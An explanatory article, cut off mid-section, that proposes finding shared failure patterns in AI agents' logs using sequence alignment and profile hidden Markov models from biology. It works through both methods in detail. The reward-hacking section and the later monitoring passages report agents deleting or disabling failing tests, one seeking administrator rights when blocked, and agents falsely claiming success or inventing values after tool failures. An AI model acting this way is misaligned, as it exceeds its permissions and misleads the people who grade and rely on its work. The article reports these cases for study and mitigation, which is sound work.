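# Finding recurring failure motifs across different AI agent architectures and models

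## What is a failure motif, and why look for one across different agents?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A coding agent given a bug report opens files, changes code, runs tests and returns a patch. Other agents fill in forms through a web browser or handle refunds in a company's support system. Agents fail fairly often, and people who read the records of failed attempts tend to get the impression that systems from different companies make the same few mistakes.

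The concept of a failure motif makes that impression testable. A failure motif is an ordered pattern of steps, possibly with gaps, that is linked to failure and appears in more than one agent system more often than expected by chance. The word comes from biology, where a motif is a short pattern that recurs across many DNA or protein sequences.

### Agents, harnesses and runs

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or press a button. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, manages context (the text the model receives at each step) and decides when a run ends. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds less obvious duties, such as deciding where to store state and how to recover when something breaks.

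*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four requirements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for observing and changing an outside environment; active management of the context; and at least one control, such as a step limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, both meet this definition. Many papers call a harness a "scaffold". An "evaluation harness" is different software that hands out test tasks and grades the results.

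A score measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in each of three harnesses on command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks in one harness and 45% in another. "More than one agent system" therefore means more than one pairing of model and harness.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and its log (also called a trajectory, trace or transcript) is an ordered list of actions and observations. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a common format that six coding agents can produce, shows what a log typically holds. Each step has a number, a time and a source (the user, the system or the agent). An agent's step can also include its message, any reasoning the model exposed, the name and arguments of each tool call, the result, and the cost.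 For example, one step might hold a call to a tool named `file_write`, with a path and some text as its arguments, and the observation "File created successfully".

A shared format doesn't make agents' logs fully comparable. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that logs with the same structure can have different meanings. One agent may edit a file with a dedicated tool while another uses a shell command, and a shell command could be a read, an edit or a test. A log also doesn't establish whether the agent completed its task. Anthropic notes that an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

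### Three runs with the same error

The runs below are invented. They come from three agents that have no tools in common.

| Step | Coding agent | Web agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the file that parses dates | Opens an expense form | Looks up an order |
| 2 | Edits the parser | Fills in the form and saves it | Submits a refund request |
| 3 | Runs the tests: one fails | Views the saved record: the date is wrong | Queries the refund: status "rejected" |
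| 4 | Reads a second file | Types in the right date and saves | Reads the list of reason codes |
| 5 | Edits the parser again | Opens the payments page | Resubmits with another code |
| 6 | Finishes: "bug fixed" | Enters the payment | Tells the customer the money is on its way |
| 7 | | Finishes: "expense processed" | Closes the ticket |

Suppose the coding agent's second edit fixed the failing test but broke another, the web form silently restored the old date, and the refund system rejected the second request because the order was too old. All three tasks fail, and if we describe each step by its purpose, all three logs show the same sequence: a check fails, the agent changes something, and it finishes without checking again. A search for matching tool names or text would miss this sequence because the logs have neither in common.

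Real agents do this too. In one run from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business web applications, Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an expense claim across three programs. The agent dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March, noticed the mistake, tried to correct it, and moved on without checking whether the correction had taken effect. It earned 16 of 20 points, but the wrong date alone was enough to fail the task.

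Estimates of how common the error is vary widely between studies. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair software and can also operate it on screen. Its reviewers found some gap in verification in 82 of 84 failed runs, using a broad label that covers any relevant behaviour the agent left unexamined. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes only 4 of 122 genuine failures to missed verification, while 36 involved an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times. The three-run example is useful because it is easy to follow, but nobody has shown that it is the most important pattern to look for.

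### Why the definition has four conditions

Order comes first because counting steps can hide important differences between runs. "Edit, test, edit, finish" and "edit, edit, test, finish" contain the same steps, but only in the second does the test cover the code that the agent submits. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of coding agents in controlled pairs. Run length was a poor guide to success because harder tasks make for longer runs, but the order in which agents read, patched and validated code consistently separated success from failure. People who select runs as training data already take order into account. The scoring guide in *MetaCurate* (2026) ranges from −2 to +2. It gives −1 to a run that tests early but not after the final edit, and reserves +2 for one that passes the relevant tests after that edit.

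A motif has to allow gaps between its steps because agents do other things in between. The coding agent read a file between the failed test and the second edit, and the web agent entered a payment between its correction and the end. In one real run that Zhao and colleagues describe, a command to change directory failed at step 2, the agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until step 23. A pattern that required adjacent steps would miss all three failures.

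However, a sound run that goes "check fails, change, check passes, finish" also contains "check fails, change, finish" in that order. The error in the table is partly the absence of a check after the change, so the gap before the finish may include reading or navigation but not a check. Any method that treats all gaps alike will confuse an agent that rechecked its work with one that didn't.

A failure motif has to be linked to failure because successful runs contain errors too. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. The broad verification gap in *CUA-SWE* appeared in 36 of 41 successful runs, which makes it nearly useless as a sign of failure. A narrower measure, whether the agent re-examined the running program after its last substantive edit, was more informative. Wang, Liang and colleagues applied it to runs in which the agent edited the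 code and had screen access. Success rates with and without this check were 45.8% and 5.7% on web tasks, 68.1% and 5.9% on server operations, and 83.7% and 10.6% on mobile apps, but they differed much less on games (16.6% and 12.8%). Some groups had as few as seven runs, and easier tasks or stronger models could explain part of the difference.

Skipping the last check also often does no harm. *Termination Lag* (2026) looked at coding runs that reached a correct patch at some point. In 38–82% of them, depending on the setting, the first edit was already correct, and the agents then used about half or more of their remaining steps on verification. The label "failed" can itself be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a web task that the grader marked as a failure although the agent had listed the right answers.

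The last condition, that the pattern recurs in several systems more often than chance would predict, is needed partly because a pattern from a single system may be a quirk of its harness. For example, if a harness stops every run after a fixed number of steps, many of its logs will end without a final check, regardless of what the model would have done next.

The other danger is coincidence. Suppose each step in a log is one of ten equally likely kinds, independent of the other steps. A given sequence of three adjacent steps would appear about 48 times in a thousand runs of 50 steps each. If any number of other steps can come between them, the same three steps would appear in order in about 89% of those runs. So finding "check fails, change, finish" in five different agents means very little until someone works out how often it would appear by chance.

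### Motifs, categories and causes

In most existing accounts of agent failure, people or models read the runs and sort them into categories. A category such as "incomplete work" describes an outcome. It covers both the web agent with its wrong date and an agent that ran out of steps halfway, though their sequences of steps have little in common. Other categories describe behaviour. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs from three models by hand and identified four recurring types of failure. One is "premature action without grounding", as when an agent guesses the layout of a database instead of inspecting it. This is closer to a motif, but a reader still has to judge whether a given run fits. A motif specifies which steps occur and in what order, so a program can search for it.

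A root cause is the reason things went wrong. Zhao and colleagues call a bad step an "error" and the final outcome a "failure", then ask what triggered the decisive error. Across 1,184 failed runs, the most frequent trigger was a false premise, at 30.7%. In one case, the agent took the message "sudo: not found" to mean that it lacked permission, when it meant only that a program was missing.

The same motif can have several causes. In the invented runs, the coding agent might have been close to its step limit, the web agent's model might treat a click on "save" as proof that the data changed, and the customer-service harness might lack a way to query a resubmitted request. A motif at the end of a log may also be a late symptom of an error near the start, since the decisive error came at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

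### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score from a grader without doing the work the grader was meant to measure. For example, an agent might be asked to repair a function for sorting dates, with a grader that runs a set of tests. The agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or delete the failing test. Either way, the tests pass but the function still does not sort dates.

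The temptation arises because developers train coding agents partly by rewarding patches that pass tests. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents solvable repair tasks and then blocked the repair, for instance by making the source folder read-only. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept retrying the write, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test. It gained nothing by this and ran out of steps, but disabling a test could earn a reward if the grader relied on the agent's copy of the tests.

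Reward hacking complicates the search for failure motifs because the grader records a successful hack as a pass. Sorting runs by the grader's verdict therefore puts hacked runs among the good ones, where the hacking pattern looks like a sign of success. Linking the pattern to failure then requires other evidence, such as hidden tests or human review.

### What a shared motif would be good for

The most direct use of a shared motif is to build a monitor that works on many systems. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) trained simple text classifiers to spot customer-service agents that claim to have finished work when the database shows otherwise. On model families absent from the training data, the classifiers reached an average AUROC of about 0.9. (AUROC here is the chance that a detector ranks a random false claim above a random true one; guessing gives 0.5.) When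 the classifiers were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.7 because they relied on each domain's vocabulary. A motif defined over the purposes of steps might transfer better between domains, but this has not been shown.

A shared pattern could also have a shared repair. For the error in the table, a harness could refuse to end a run until the failed check has run again. There is some evidence that small fixes carry over between systems:

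- *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) concerns agents that invent a value when a tool returns none. One sentence added to the instructions cut dishonest reports roughly tenfold and worked unchanged in three other harnesses.
- Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found that six models falsely reported success after a tool failure in 22.8% of responses, and in 0.8% when they had to fill in a structured statement of evidence.
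- Chen and colleagues gave blocked agents a tool for asking a human for help. The share of runs that used up their whole budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, yet one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely called the tool and hardly improved.

The Qwen result is a reason for caution, since systems can share a failure without responding to the same cure.

Finally, a motif that has appeared in many systems may also appear in a new one. Developers could search a new agent's first logs for known motifs before they have collected enough of its failures to study. This probably matters most for failures that are rare or expensive.

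### The proposal

Biologists have developed tools, mainly sequence alignment and profile hidden Markov models, to find patterns in sequences that differ in length and in most of their letters. The proposal is to apply these methods to agent failures by writing each run as a string of symbols, aligning failing runs from many agent systems, and building from them a statistical model for searching new logs. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work, *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025), aligns the steps of models' solutions to mathematics problems with those of expert solutions.

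How good the proposal is depends on which parts of the biological method still work on agent logs, how researchers rule out chance matches, and whether the analogy with biology misleads people about why two agents fail alike.

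## How do sequence alignment and profile HMMs find a shared pattern?

If R stands for a read, E for an edit, F for a failing test, P for a passing test and S for submission, the coding agent's run in the table of invented runs is R E F R E S. Other agents will do much the same with more or less reading. For example, R E F E S leaves out the second read, and R R E F R E S adds one at the start. A person can easily see that these are versions of one sequence. But a program that compares R E F E S with R R E F R E S position by position finds a match only at the first R, because the extra read shifts every later step.

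Biologists face a harder version of the same problem. Krogh (1998), in *An Introduction to Hidden Markov Models for Biological Sequences*, notes that related proteins often share fewer than 30% of their amino acids. Biologists use sequence alignment to work out which parts of two sequences correspond. They then use a profile hidden Markov model (profile HMM) to turn a set of aligned sequences into a table of probabilities that a program can use to search for more members of the set.

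### Aligning two whole runs

An alignment writes sequences in rows so that corresponding symbols share a column. A dash, called a gap, marks a place where a symbol has no counterpart:

```
-  R  E  F  -  E  S
R  R  E  F  R  E  S
```

Suppose a column with two identical symbols earns 2 points, and a column with two different symbols or a gap loses 1. This alignment has five matches and two gaps, so it scores 10 − 2 = 8.

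Checking every alignment for a better one is not practical, because even these two short runs can be aligned in 7,183 ways, and two runs of 50 steps in about 10³⁷. Needleman and Wunsch (1970), in *A General Method Applicable to the Search for Similarities*, found a way to get the best score without listing the alignments. The last column of any alignment either pairs the final symbols of the two sequences or sets one of them against a gap. In the best alignment, the columns before the last must be the best alignment of the remaining symbols, since otherwise a better beginning would improve the total.

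Call the runs a and b, and let D(i, j) be the best score for aligning the first i symbols of a with the first j symbols of b. In its usual modern form, the rule is:

```
D(i, j) = the largest of
    D(i-1, j-1) + s(a_i, b_j)    pair the two symbols
    D(i-1, j)   - 1              set a_i against a gap
    D(i, j-1)   - 1              set b_j against a gap
```

Here s is +2 for identical symbols and −1 for different ones. D(0, 0) is 0, and aligning k symbols with nothing costs k points. A program can then fill in a table row by row:

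| | start | R | R | E | F | R | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −7 |
| **R** | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| **E** | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **F** | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **E** | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **S** | −5 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

For example, the 5 in the F row comes from the 3 diagonally above it plus 2 for matching F with F. The bottom right cell holds 8, the score for the two complete runs. To recover the alignment, the program works back from that cell, moving each time to the neighbour that produced the current value. Near the start there is a tie, because the R in the shorter run can match either of the first two Rs in the longer one. Ties like this will be common in agent logs, where the same action often occurs several times in a row.

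Needleman and Wunsch started from the ends of the sequences and worked backwards, which gives the same answer as working forwards. In *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) tried their method for a different purpose, using it and a related alignment method to reward a language model when its reasoning steps resemble a reference solution.

### Finding the part that two runs share

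A global alignment has to account for every step of both runs, which is a drawback if the shared pattern takes up six steps of a hundred-step run. If the agent that produced R R E F R E S had read another 20 files before its first edit, the global score would drop from 8 to −12, even though the part of the run that matters would be the same.

Smith and Waterman (1981), in *Identification of Common Molecular Subsequences*, changed the rule so that an alignment can begin and end anywhere. With the scores used here, their version is:

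```
H(i, j) = the largest of
    H(i-1, j-1) + s(a_i, b_j)
    H(i-1, j)   - 1
    H(i, j-1)   - 1
    0
```

The first row and column now hold zeros. The zero in the rule means that a poor beginning never counts against what follows, because the program can drop it and start afresh. The best local score is the largest value anywhere in the table, and the program traces back from there until it reaches a zero. For the two example runs the result is 9:

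```
R  E  F  -  E  S
R  E  F  R  E  S
```

The five matches are the same as before. The local score is one point higher only because the alignment now leaves out the first R of the longer run, which removes the gap penalty for it. With 20 more reads at the start, the local score would still be 9.

Smith and Waterman also described how to find the next best pair of segments, by tracing back from the largest value that the first alignment didn't use. If an agent makes the same mistake twice in one run, this would recover both cases. Altschul (1990) notes that people searching databases generally prefer local measures, because stretches with no similarity don't affect the score. Local measures make sense for failure motifs for the same reason. Global alignment seems more useful for finding the step at which several attempts at one task diverged.

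### What a match is worth

The scores of +2 and −1 were arbitrary. A better approach is to ask how much evidence each pair of symbols provides that two sequences are related. Let p(a, b) be the probability of finding symbols a and b paired in an alignment of related sequences, and let f(a) and f(b) be their overall frequencies. If the sequences were unrelated, the pair would occur with probability f(a)f(b). The log-odds score is the logarithm of the ratio:

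```
s(a, b) = log2 [ p(a, b) / ( f(a) f(b) ) ]
```

With base 2, the unit is the bit. A score of 1 bit means the pair is twice as likely under relatedness as under chance, and a negative score means it is less likely. Because probabilities of independent events multiply, their logarithms add, which is why summing over columns is justified if the columns are independent. (They usually aren't, in proteins or in agent runs, but the approximation has worked well in biology.)

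Log-odds scoring gives some matches much higher scores than others. In the data behind BLOSUM62, a widely used set of scores, the rare amino acid tryptophan aligns with itself about 38 times as often as chance would predict, while leucine, a common one, does so only about 4 times as often. Their rounded scores are 11 and 4, in units of half a bit.

Anyone who picks match and mismatch scores because they look reasonable is also assuming how similar related runs are, probably without meaning to. If the five step symbols are equally common, scores of +2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch are right (up to a scaling factor) when about 49% of paired steps in related runs are identical. If 80% were identical, the log-odds scores would be +2 and −2 bits.

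Biologists estimate p(a, b) from sequences that they already know to be related, and they collect the results in a substitution matrix, a table with a score for every pair of amino acids. The two best-known families of matrices differ in how they handle distant relatives:

- **PAM.** As *Next-generation development and application of codon model in evolution* recounts, Margaret Dayhoff's team aligned closely related proteins from 71 groups and counted the changes. One PAM unit is the amount of evolution that alters 1% of amino acids. Multiplying the PAM1 matrix by itself 60 times gives PAM60, which suits more distant relatives. This assumes that a long stretch of evolution behaves like many short ones in a row.
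- **BLOSUM.** The counts come directly from more distant relatives, with no extrapolation. *The ranging of amino acids substitution matrices of various types* gives the source as about 2,000 blocks of aligned segments, from more than 500 groups of proteins. Sequences that are very similar count as one, so that a large group of near-copies doesn't dominate.

An equivalent matrix for agents would give partial credit for pairing, say, a search with a read. Estimating one would require a set of agent runs with known relationships, which nobody has.

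### What a gap should cost

If gaps carry no penalty, almost any two sequences can look alike. Needleman and Wunsch compared two related proteins, human beta-hemoglobin and whale myoglobin. Without a gap penalty, they could match 63 amino acids, but this took at least 35 gaps, and shuffled versions of the hemoglobin sequence scored 55.6 on average. When each gap subtracted as much as one match added, the real score fell to 38 and the shuffled average to 27.8, so the difference grew from 7.4 to 10.2 points. For ribonuclease and lysozyme, which they expected to be unrelated, the real and shuffled scores were close with or without the penalty.

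A fixed penalty for every missing symbol has a different problem. If an agent reads six files between a failing test and its next edit, it has made one detour, but a fixed penalty treats it as six. Biologists therefore often use an affine gap penalty, which is larger for opening a gap than for extending it. Smith and Waterman's worked example adds 1 point for a match and subtracts 1 + k/3 points for a gap of length k. A single gap of six symbols therefore subtracts 3 points, while six separate gaps of one symbol subtract 8.

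Even an affine gap penalty applies equally everywhere in the sequence. Extra steps between a failed test and the next edit may be routine, while extra steps between the last edit and submission may be a careful agent checking its work. Two runs don't contain enough information to set different penalties for different positions, but a larger set of runs does.

### Aligning more than two runs

The third run, R E F S, comes from an agent that submitted immediately after the failing test. Needleman and Wunsch pointed out that their table can align n sequences if it has n dimensions, but this quickly becomes impractical, since aligning 30 runs of 50 steps would take about 10⁵¹ cells.

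Most programs use progressive alignment instead. *ProbPFP*, which describes one such program, gives the core idea: align the closest pair, treat the result as a single item, and repeat until only one item is left. A guide tree, built from the similarities between pairs, determines the order. In the example, the first two runs are the closest pair by raw score, at 8. R E F E S and R E F S score 7, and R R E F R E S and R E F S score 5. Adding the third run to the alignment of the first two gives:

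| | extra | read | edit | failing test | extra | second edit | submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | – | R | E | F | – | E | S |
| Run 2 | R | R | E | F | R | E | S |
| Run 3 | – | R | E | F | – | – | S |

The weakness of basic progressive alignment is that it never revises an early decision. Suppose a program begins by aligning R E S with R E F E S. The lone edit can align with either of the two edits for a score of 4, and the program picks the first. If later runs look like R F E S, the edit just before submission is probably the one that most runs share, so the lone edit probably belongs there. But its position is already fixed, and the program adds every later run to an alignment that contains the mistake.

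*The accuracy of several multiple sequence alignment programs for proteins* describes ProbCons, which uses two partial remedies. It lets all the sequences influence each pairwise comparison before it starts building the alignment. Afterwards, it repeatedly splits the finished alignment into two random groups and realigns them. Agent runs would probably need something similar, because a five-letter alphabet produces far more ties than the 20 amino acids do.

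### From an alignment to a profile HMM

A search pattern written from the finished alignment, such as a read, an edit, a failing test, perhaps another edit, and a submission, either matches a sequence or doesn't, so it can't separate typical sequences from unusual ones. In Krogh's example of five short DNA sequences, a pattern loose enough to accept all five also accepts a sequence that has the unusual letter in every position. A hidden Markov model built from the same five sequences gives that sequence a probability about 2,000 times lower than the most typical one.

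A hidden Markov model is a description of a random process that produces sequences. The process moves from state to state with fixed transition probabilities, and most states emit a symbol according to their own emission probabilities. It is "hidden" because an observer has only the symbols and must infer which states produced them. Krogh, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *Hidden Markov Models in Computational Biology*, designed a version for protein families that has three kinds of state for each position:

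- A **match state** stands for a column that most of the sequences share. It has its own probability for each symbol.
- An **insert state** produces extra symbols between two such columns. It can lead back to itself, so an insertion can have any length.
- A **delete state** produces nothing. It lets a sequence skip a column.

In the three-run alignment, five columns have a symbol in at least two runs, so the model has five match states: read, edit, failing test, second edit and submit. Each row of the alignment corresponds to a path through the model, following rules given in lecture notes from the University of Washington. In these shared columns, a symbol corresponds to a match state and a gap to a delete state. In any other column, a symbol corresponds to an insert state and a gap is ignored. Run 3, for instance, passes through the match states for read, edit and failing test, then the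 delete state for the second edit, then the match state for submit.

We can now build the model by counting the symbols in each column. All three runs have R in the "read" column, so counting alone would give R a probability of 3/3 = 1 and every other symbol a probability of 0. A run with any other symbol in that position would then score minus infinity, based on only three examples. The standard way to prevent this is to add pseudocounts, which are imaginary observations that stand for what the data might have missed. Adding one for each of the five symbols gives R a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 0.5 and every other symbol a probability of 1/8.

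How much evidence an R in that column provides depends on how common reads are in general. If reads make up 20% of all steps, the score is log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32 bits. If they make up 45%, the score is only log₂(0.5/0.45) = 0.15 bits, because agents read files nearly half the time anyway.

Part of that drop comes from the pseudocounts, which treat all five symbols as equally likely. Krogh recommends pseudocounts in proportion to overall frequencies as the minimum for real work. That would raise the probability of R to 0.66 and the score to 0.54 bits. But more data can raise a common action's score only so far. Even if a thousand failing runs all had a read in the same place, the score couldn't exceed log₂(1/0.45) = 1.15 bits. An action that makes up 1% of steps could score up to 6.6 bits. A motif made of reads and edits would therefore have to be long to be meaningful, while one that includes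 a rare action, such as changing a test's permissions, could be short.

Transition probabilities also come from counts. After the failing test, one run went straight to the second edit, one inserted a read first and one skipped the second edit. With one pseudocount added for each option, all three have probability 1/3. After the first read, all three runs went straight to the first edit, so that option has probability 4/6 and the other two have 1/6 each.

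This gives gap penalties that differ by position. Compared with going straight on, inserting a step adds a penalty of 1 bit after the failing test and 3.6 bits after the first read. Eddy's *Profile hidden Markov models* explains why these penalties are better founded than hand-picked ones. With hand-picked penalties, a researcher could raise the scores of the training sequences just by setting the penalties to zero. In an HMM, the probabilities of the options at each state must add up to 1, so lowering the penalty for an insertion raises the penalty for not having one.

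### Scoring a fourth run

In a new run, R E F R S, the agent saw a test fail, read a file and submitted without a second edit. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each symbol makes up 20% of all steps and that insert states emit symbols at the same rates. An inserted symbol therefore scores zero, apart from the transitions.

The model can produce this run in several ways, because there is more than one explanation for the last read. For any one explanation, the score is the product of the transition probabilities and of each symbol's probability relative to its background rate. If the read takes the place of the second edit, the transitions multiply to 0.0356. The four conserved symbols contribute a factor of 2.5 each and the misplaced read contributes 0.71, or 27.9 altogether. The product is 0.99. These are the three likeliest paths:

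| What happened to the last read | Odds against background | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| It stands where the second edit should be | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| It is an insertion, and the run then skips the second edit | 0.29 | −1.8 |
| The run skips the second edit, and the read is an insertion before submission | 0.19 | −2.4 |

The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path. It fills in a table much like the one for pairwise alignment, with one run replaced by the states of the model. For each state and each position in the run, it keeps the score of the best route so far:

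```
match_k(i)  = log2[ e_k(x_i) / f(x_i) ]
              + best of { match, insert, delete }_(k-1) (i-1) + transition
insert_k(i) = log2[ emission / background ]
              + best of { match, insert, delete }_k (i-1) + transition
delete_k(i) = best of { match, insert, delete }_(k-1) (i) + transition
```

Here e_k(x_i) is the probability that match state k emits the run's i-th symbol, f is that symbol's background rate, and "transition" is the logarithm of the relevant transition probability. A match corresponds to a diagonal move in the earlier table, and an insertion or deletion corresponds to a gap in one of the two sequences. Tracing the choices backward gives the path, which also aligns the new run to the rest of the family. The Viterbi score is −0.01 bits for R E F R S and 1.6 bits for run 1, so by this measure the model explains R E F R S no better than chance does.

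The forward algorithm uses the same table but adds the probabilities of all routes into a cell instead of keeping only the best. The three paths in the table add up to 1.47, and all possible paths add up to 2.26, or 1.2 bits. The run is therefore more than twice as likely under the model as under the background, although no single path is. This would still be weak evidence, and the score needed for strong evidence depends on how many runs someone has searched.

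Krogh wrote in 1998 that the two methods usually give very similar results, and that the forward score was more natural in theory but uncommon in sequence comparison. Frith (2024), in *A simple method for finding related sequences by adding probabilities*, reported that adding up alternative alignments finds distant relationships better than standard alignment does, "at least in a few tests". *How sequence alignment scores correspond to probability models* points out that alignments are often uncertain where sequences have diverged a lot or are repetitive. Agent runs diverge a lot and repeat many actions from a small alphabet, so the forward score is probably the better choice for them. The toy model exaggerates the gap between the two scores because, with only three training runs, the pseudocounts spread probability over many unlikely paths.

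### When a gap contains the evidence

Two more runs, R E F E R S and R E F E P S, both have a Viterbi score of −1.0 bits, although only the second agent checked its repair. After its second edit, the first agent reads a file and submits, while the second reruns the test, sees it pass and submits. The scores are equal because the best path for each run treats the second edit as an insertion and puts the next step, the read or the passing test, in the column for the second edit, where both are equally unexpected.

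A profile HMM's structure can handle this, but only with the right data. Eddy notes that insert states don't have to use background rates. In proteins, insertions tend to occur in surface loops and so favour amino acids that mix well with water, and a model can learn that preference. If a larger collection of unchecked failures showed that P has a probability of only 0.01 in every state after the failing test, each P there would lower the score by 4.3 bits. Eddy also mentions training methods that choose a model for how well it separates known members of a family from known non-members. For failure motifs, successful runs would be the natural non-members.

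A profile HMM of any size scores each symbol without regard to the symbols elsewhere in the run, so it can't capture some relationships between distant steps. Eddy gives the example of RNA, where two distant positions must pair, so the combination matters more than either letter. The agent equivalent might be whether the test that finally passed is the one that failed earlier. The model can't represent this if every passing test is encoded as the same letter.

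A match to a family also doesn't guarantee that a sequence shares the family's function. Krogh and colleagues built an HMM for the region that makes a protein a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. The sequences it picked out included nine guanylyl cyclases, which have the conserved features of that region, but nobody had observed kinase activity there. Likewise, a run that matches a failure motif may still succeed.

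### Finding a motif without an alignment

Krogh and colleagues showed that a program can learn the alignment from unaligned sequences instead of being given one. It starts with a rough guess at the model's probabilities, works out how likely each path through the model is for each training sequence, and recalculates the probabilities from counts weighted by those likelihoods. It repeats the last two steps until the probabilities settle, often in fewer than ten rounds. This is a case of expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models when part of the data is missing, which here is the alignment.

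The researchers tested this on globins, the family that includes hemoglobin. They trained the model on about 400 unaligned sequences, then searched a protein database. With a suitable cut-off, the model missed 2 of 628 globins and picked up essentially no false ones. They also trained ten models together on the whole mixed set. Three ended up with no sequences, and the other seven divided the sequences into groups that largely matched the known subfamilies, including alpha chains, beta chains and myoglobins. If this worked for agents, it could sort unlabelled failures into types.

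However, EM improves its starting guess only until no small change helps, and a different start can lead to a better answer. Krogh and colleagues ran the training about 20 times from different model lengths, adding random noise along the way, and the results varied considerably in quality. They also had to adjust the model's length during training, removing a position when more than half the sequences skipped it and adding positions where more than half had insertions. Eddy advises starting from an existing alignment whenever possible.

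An easier task is to find a short block without gaps that occurs somewhere in every sequence, and one way to do this is Gibbs sampling. The program starts with a random window of fixed width in each sequence. It then sets one sequence aside, builds a small profile from the windows in the others, and uses the profile to score every window in the sequence it set aside. It picks that sequence's new window at random, with higher-scoring windows more likely to be chosen. It repeats these steps many times, setting aside a different sequence each time.

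Take windows of three steps, and suppose the current choice in runs 1 and 3 is R E F. With add-one pseudocounts, the five windows of run 2 have these chances of being the next choice:

| Window in run 2 | Chance |
|---|---|
| R E F | 66% |
| R E S | 22% |
| R R E | 7% |
| E F R | 2% |
| F R E | 2% |

The sampler chooses at random so that it can sometimes move away from a bad start, where a program that always took the best window could get stuck. Eddy notes that Gibbs sampling seems better than standard training at avoiding false optima. MEME, another widely used motif finder, uses EM, so it would keep all five windows and weight them by percentages like these when it next updates the profile.

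R E F is the only three-step block that all three runs in the example share, but many successful coding runs probably begin the same way. These runs are suspicious because a submission follows a failing test without a passing one in between. A single block without gaps can't express that pattern, because the number of steps between F and S varies from run to run. Eddy reviews programs such as META-MEME that join several blocks with variable-length spacers, and this design seems closer to what a failure motif needs. But a motif finder returns whatever is common in its input, so if it is given only failed runs, it will return the normal habits of coding agents along with their mistakes.

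### Why a profile finds more distant relatives

Two sequences in the same family can differ so much that comparing them directly misses their relationship. A profile can still match both, because it weights each position by how conserved it is across the family.

Suppose 30 aligned runs have ten columns, of which three are the same in every run and seven vary freely. A new run matches one of the 30 in the three conserved columns and nowhere else. Comparing those two runs directly, with +2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, gives 3 × 2 − 7 = −1, so they look unrelated. In a profile built from all 30 runs, each conserved column adds about 2.1 bits to the new run's score (again with a background rate of 20%), and each variable column adds roughly zero whatever symbol it contains. The new run scores about 6.4 bits before transition scores are included.

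Results on proteins support this. *Protein multiple sequence alignment and flexible pattern matching* (1990) compared methods that use one sequence with methods that use several, and found that flexible patterns derived from aligned families did best on the globins. PSI-BLAST, a fast search program, automates the idea. It starts with one sequence, finds its close relatives, builds a profile from them and searches again with that profile. It adds the relatives that the original sequence missed to the alignment and repeats the cycle until it finds no new ones. A researcher could start the same way from a single well-understood agent failure. But one wrong inclusion can change the profile so that it matches more sequences like the wrong one.

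Researchers can also compare one new sequence with a library of profiles, such as Pfam for proteins. Eddy reports that early versions of Pfam recognised about 27% of the predicted proteins of the worm *C. elegans* with 175 models, 35% with 527 and 42% with 806. A few large families account for a disproportionate share of all proteins, so the first models recognised the most proteins and later ones added fewer. If agent failures are as unevenly distributed, a small library could catch many of the common ones, but each rare failure would need its own profile, built from very few examples.

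## How is an agent's run turned into a string of symbols, and what has that shown so far?

To turn an agent's log into a string, someone has to choose an alphabet, with letters such as R for a read and F for a failing test. They also have to write the encoding, the rule that gives each step one symbol. An alignment program works only on these symbols, so if two different actions share a letter, no scoring scheme can separate them afterwards.

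Three studies of agents show how much the choice matters. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, uses four letters: X for explore, E for execute, P for plan and V for verify. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, use three, for the phases of a repair: L for localising the bug, P for patching and V for validating. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, use eight labels, including "explore", "generate fix" and "run tests". (P has now stood for a passing test, a plan and a patch, which is a small warning about comparing strings between papers.)

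The invented coding agent saw a test fail, read a second file, edited again and submitted without another check. Its run comes out like this:

| Encoding | The coding agent's run |
|---|---|
| Letters in the alignment examples | R E F R E S |
| Deng, with the rule for SWE-agent | X E V X E V |
| Liu and colleagues | L P V L P |
| Bouzenia and Pradel | Explore, Generate fix, Run tests, Explore, Generate fix |

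Only the first string records that the test failed. The others use one symbol for running a test, whatever the result, so "test fails, edit, finish" and "test passes, edit, finish" look the same. Deng's rule for SWE-agent, a widely used harness for repairing code, also counts the submit command as verification, so an edit submitted without a final test looks like one that was tested.

### Letters that depend on context

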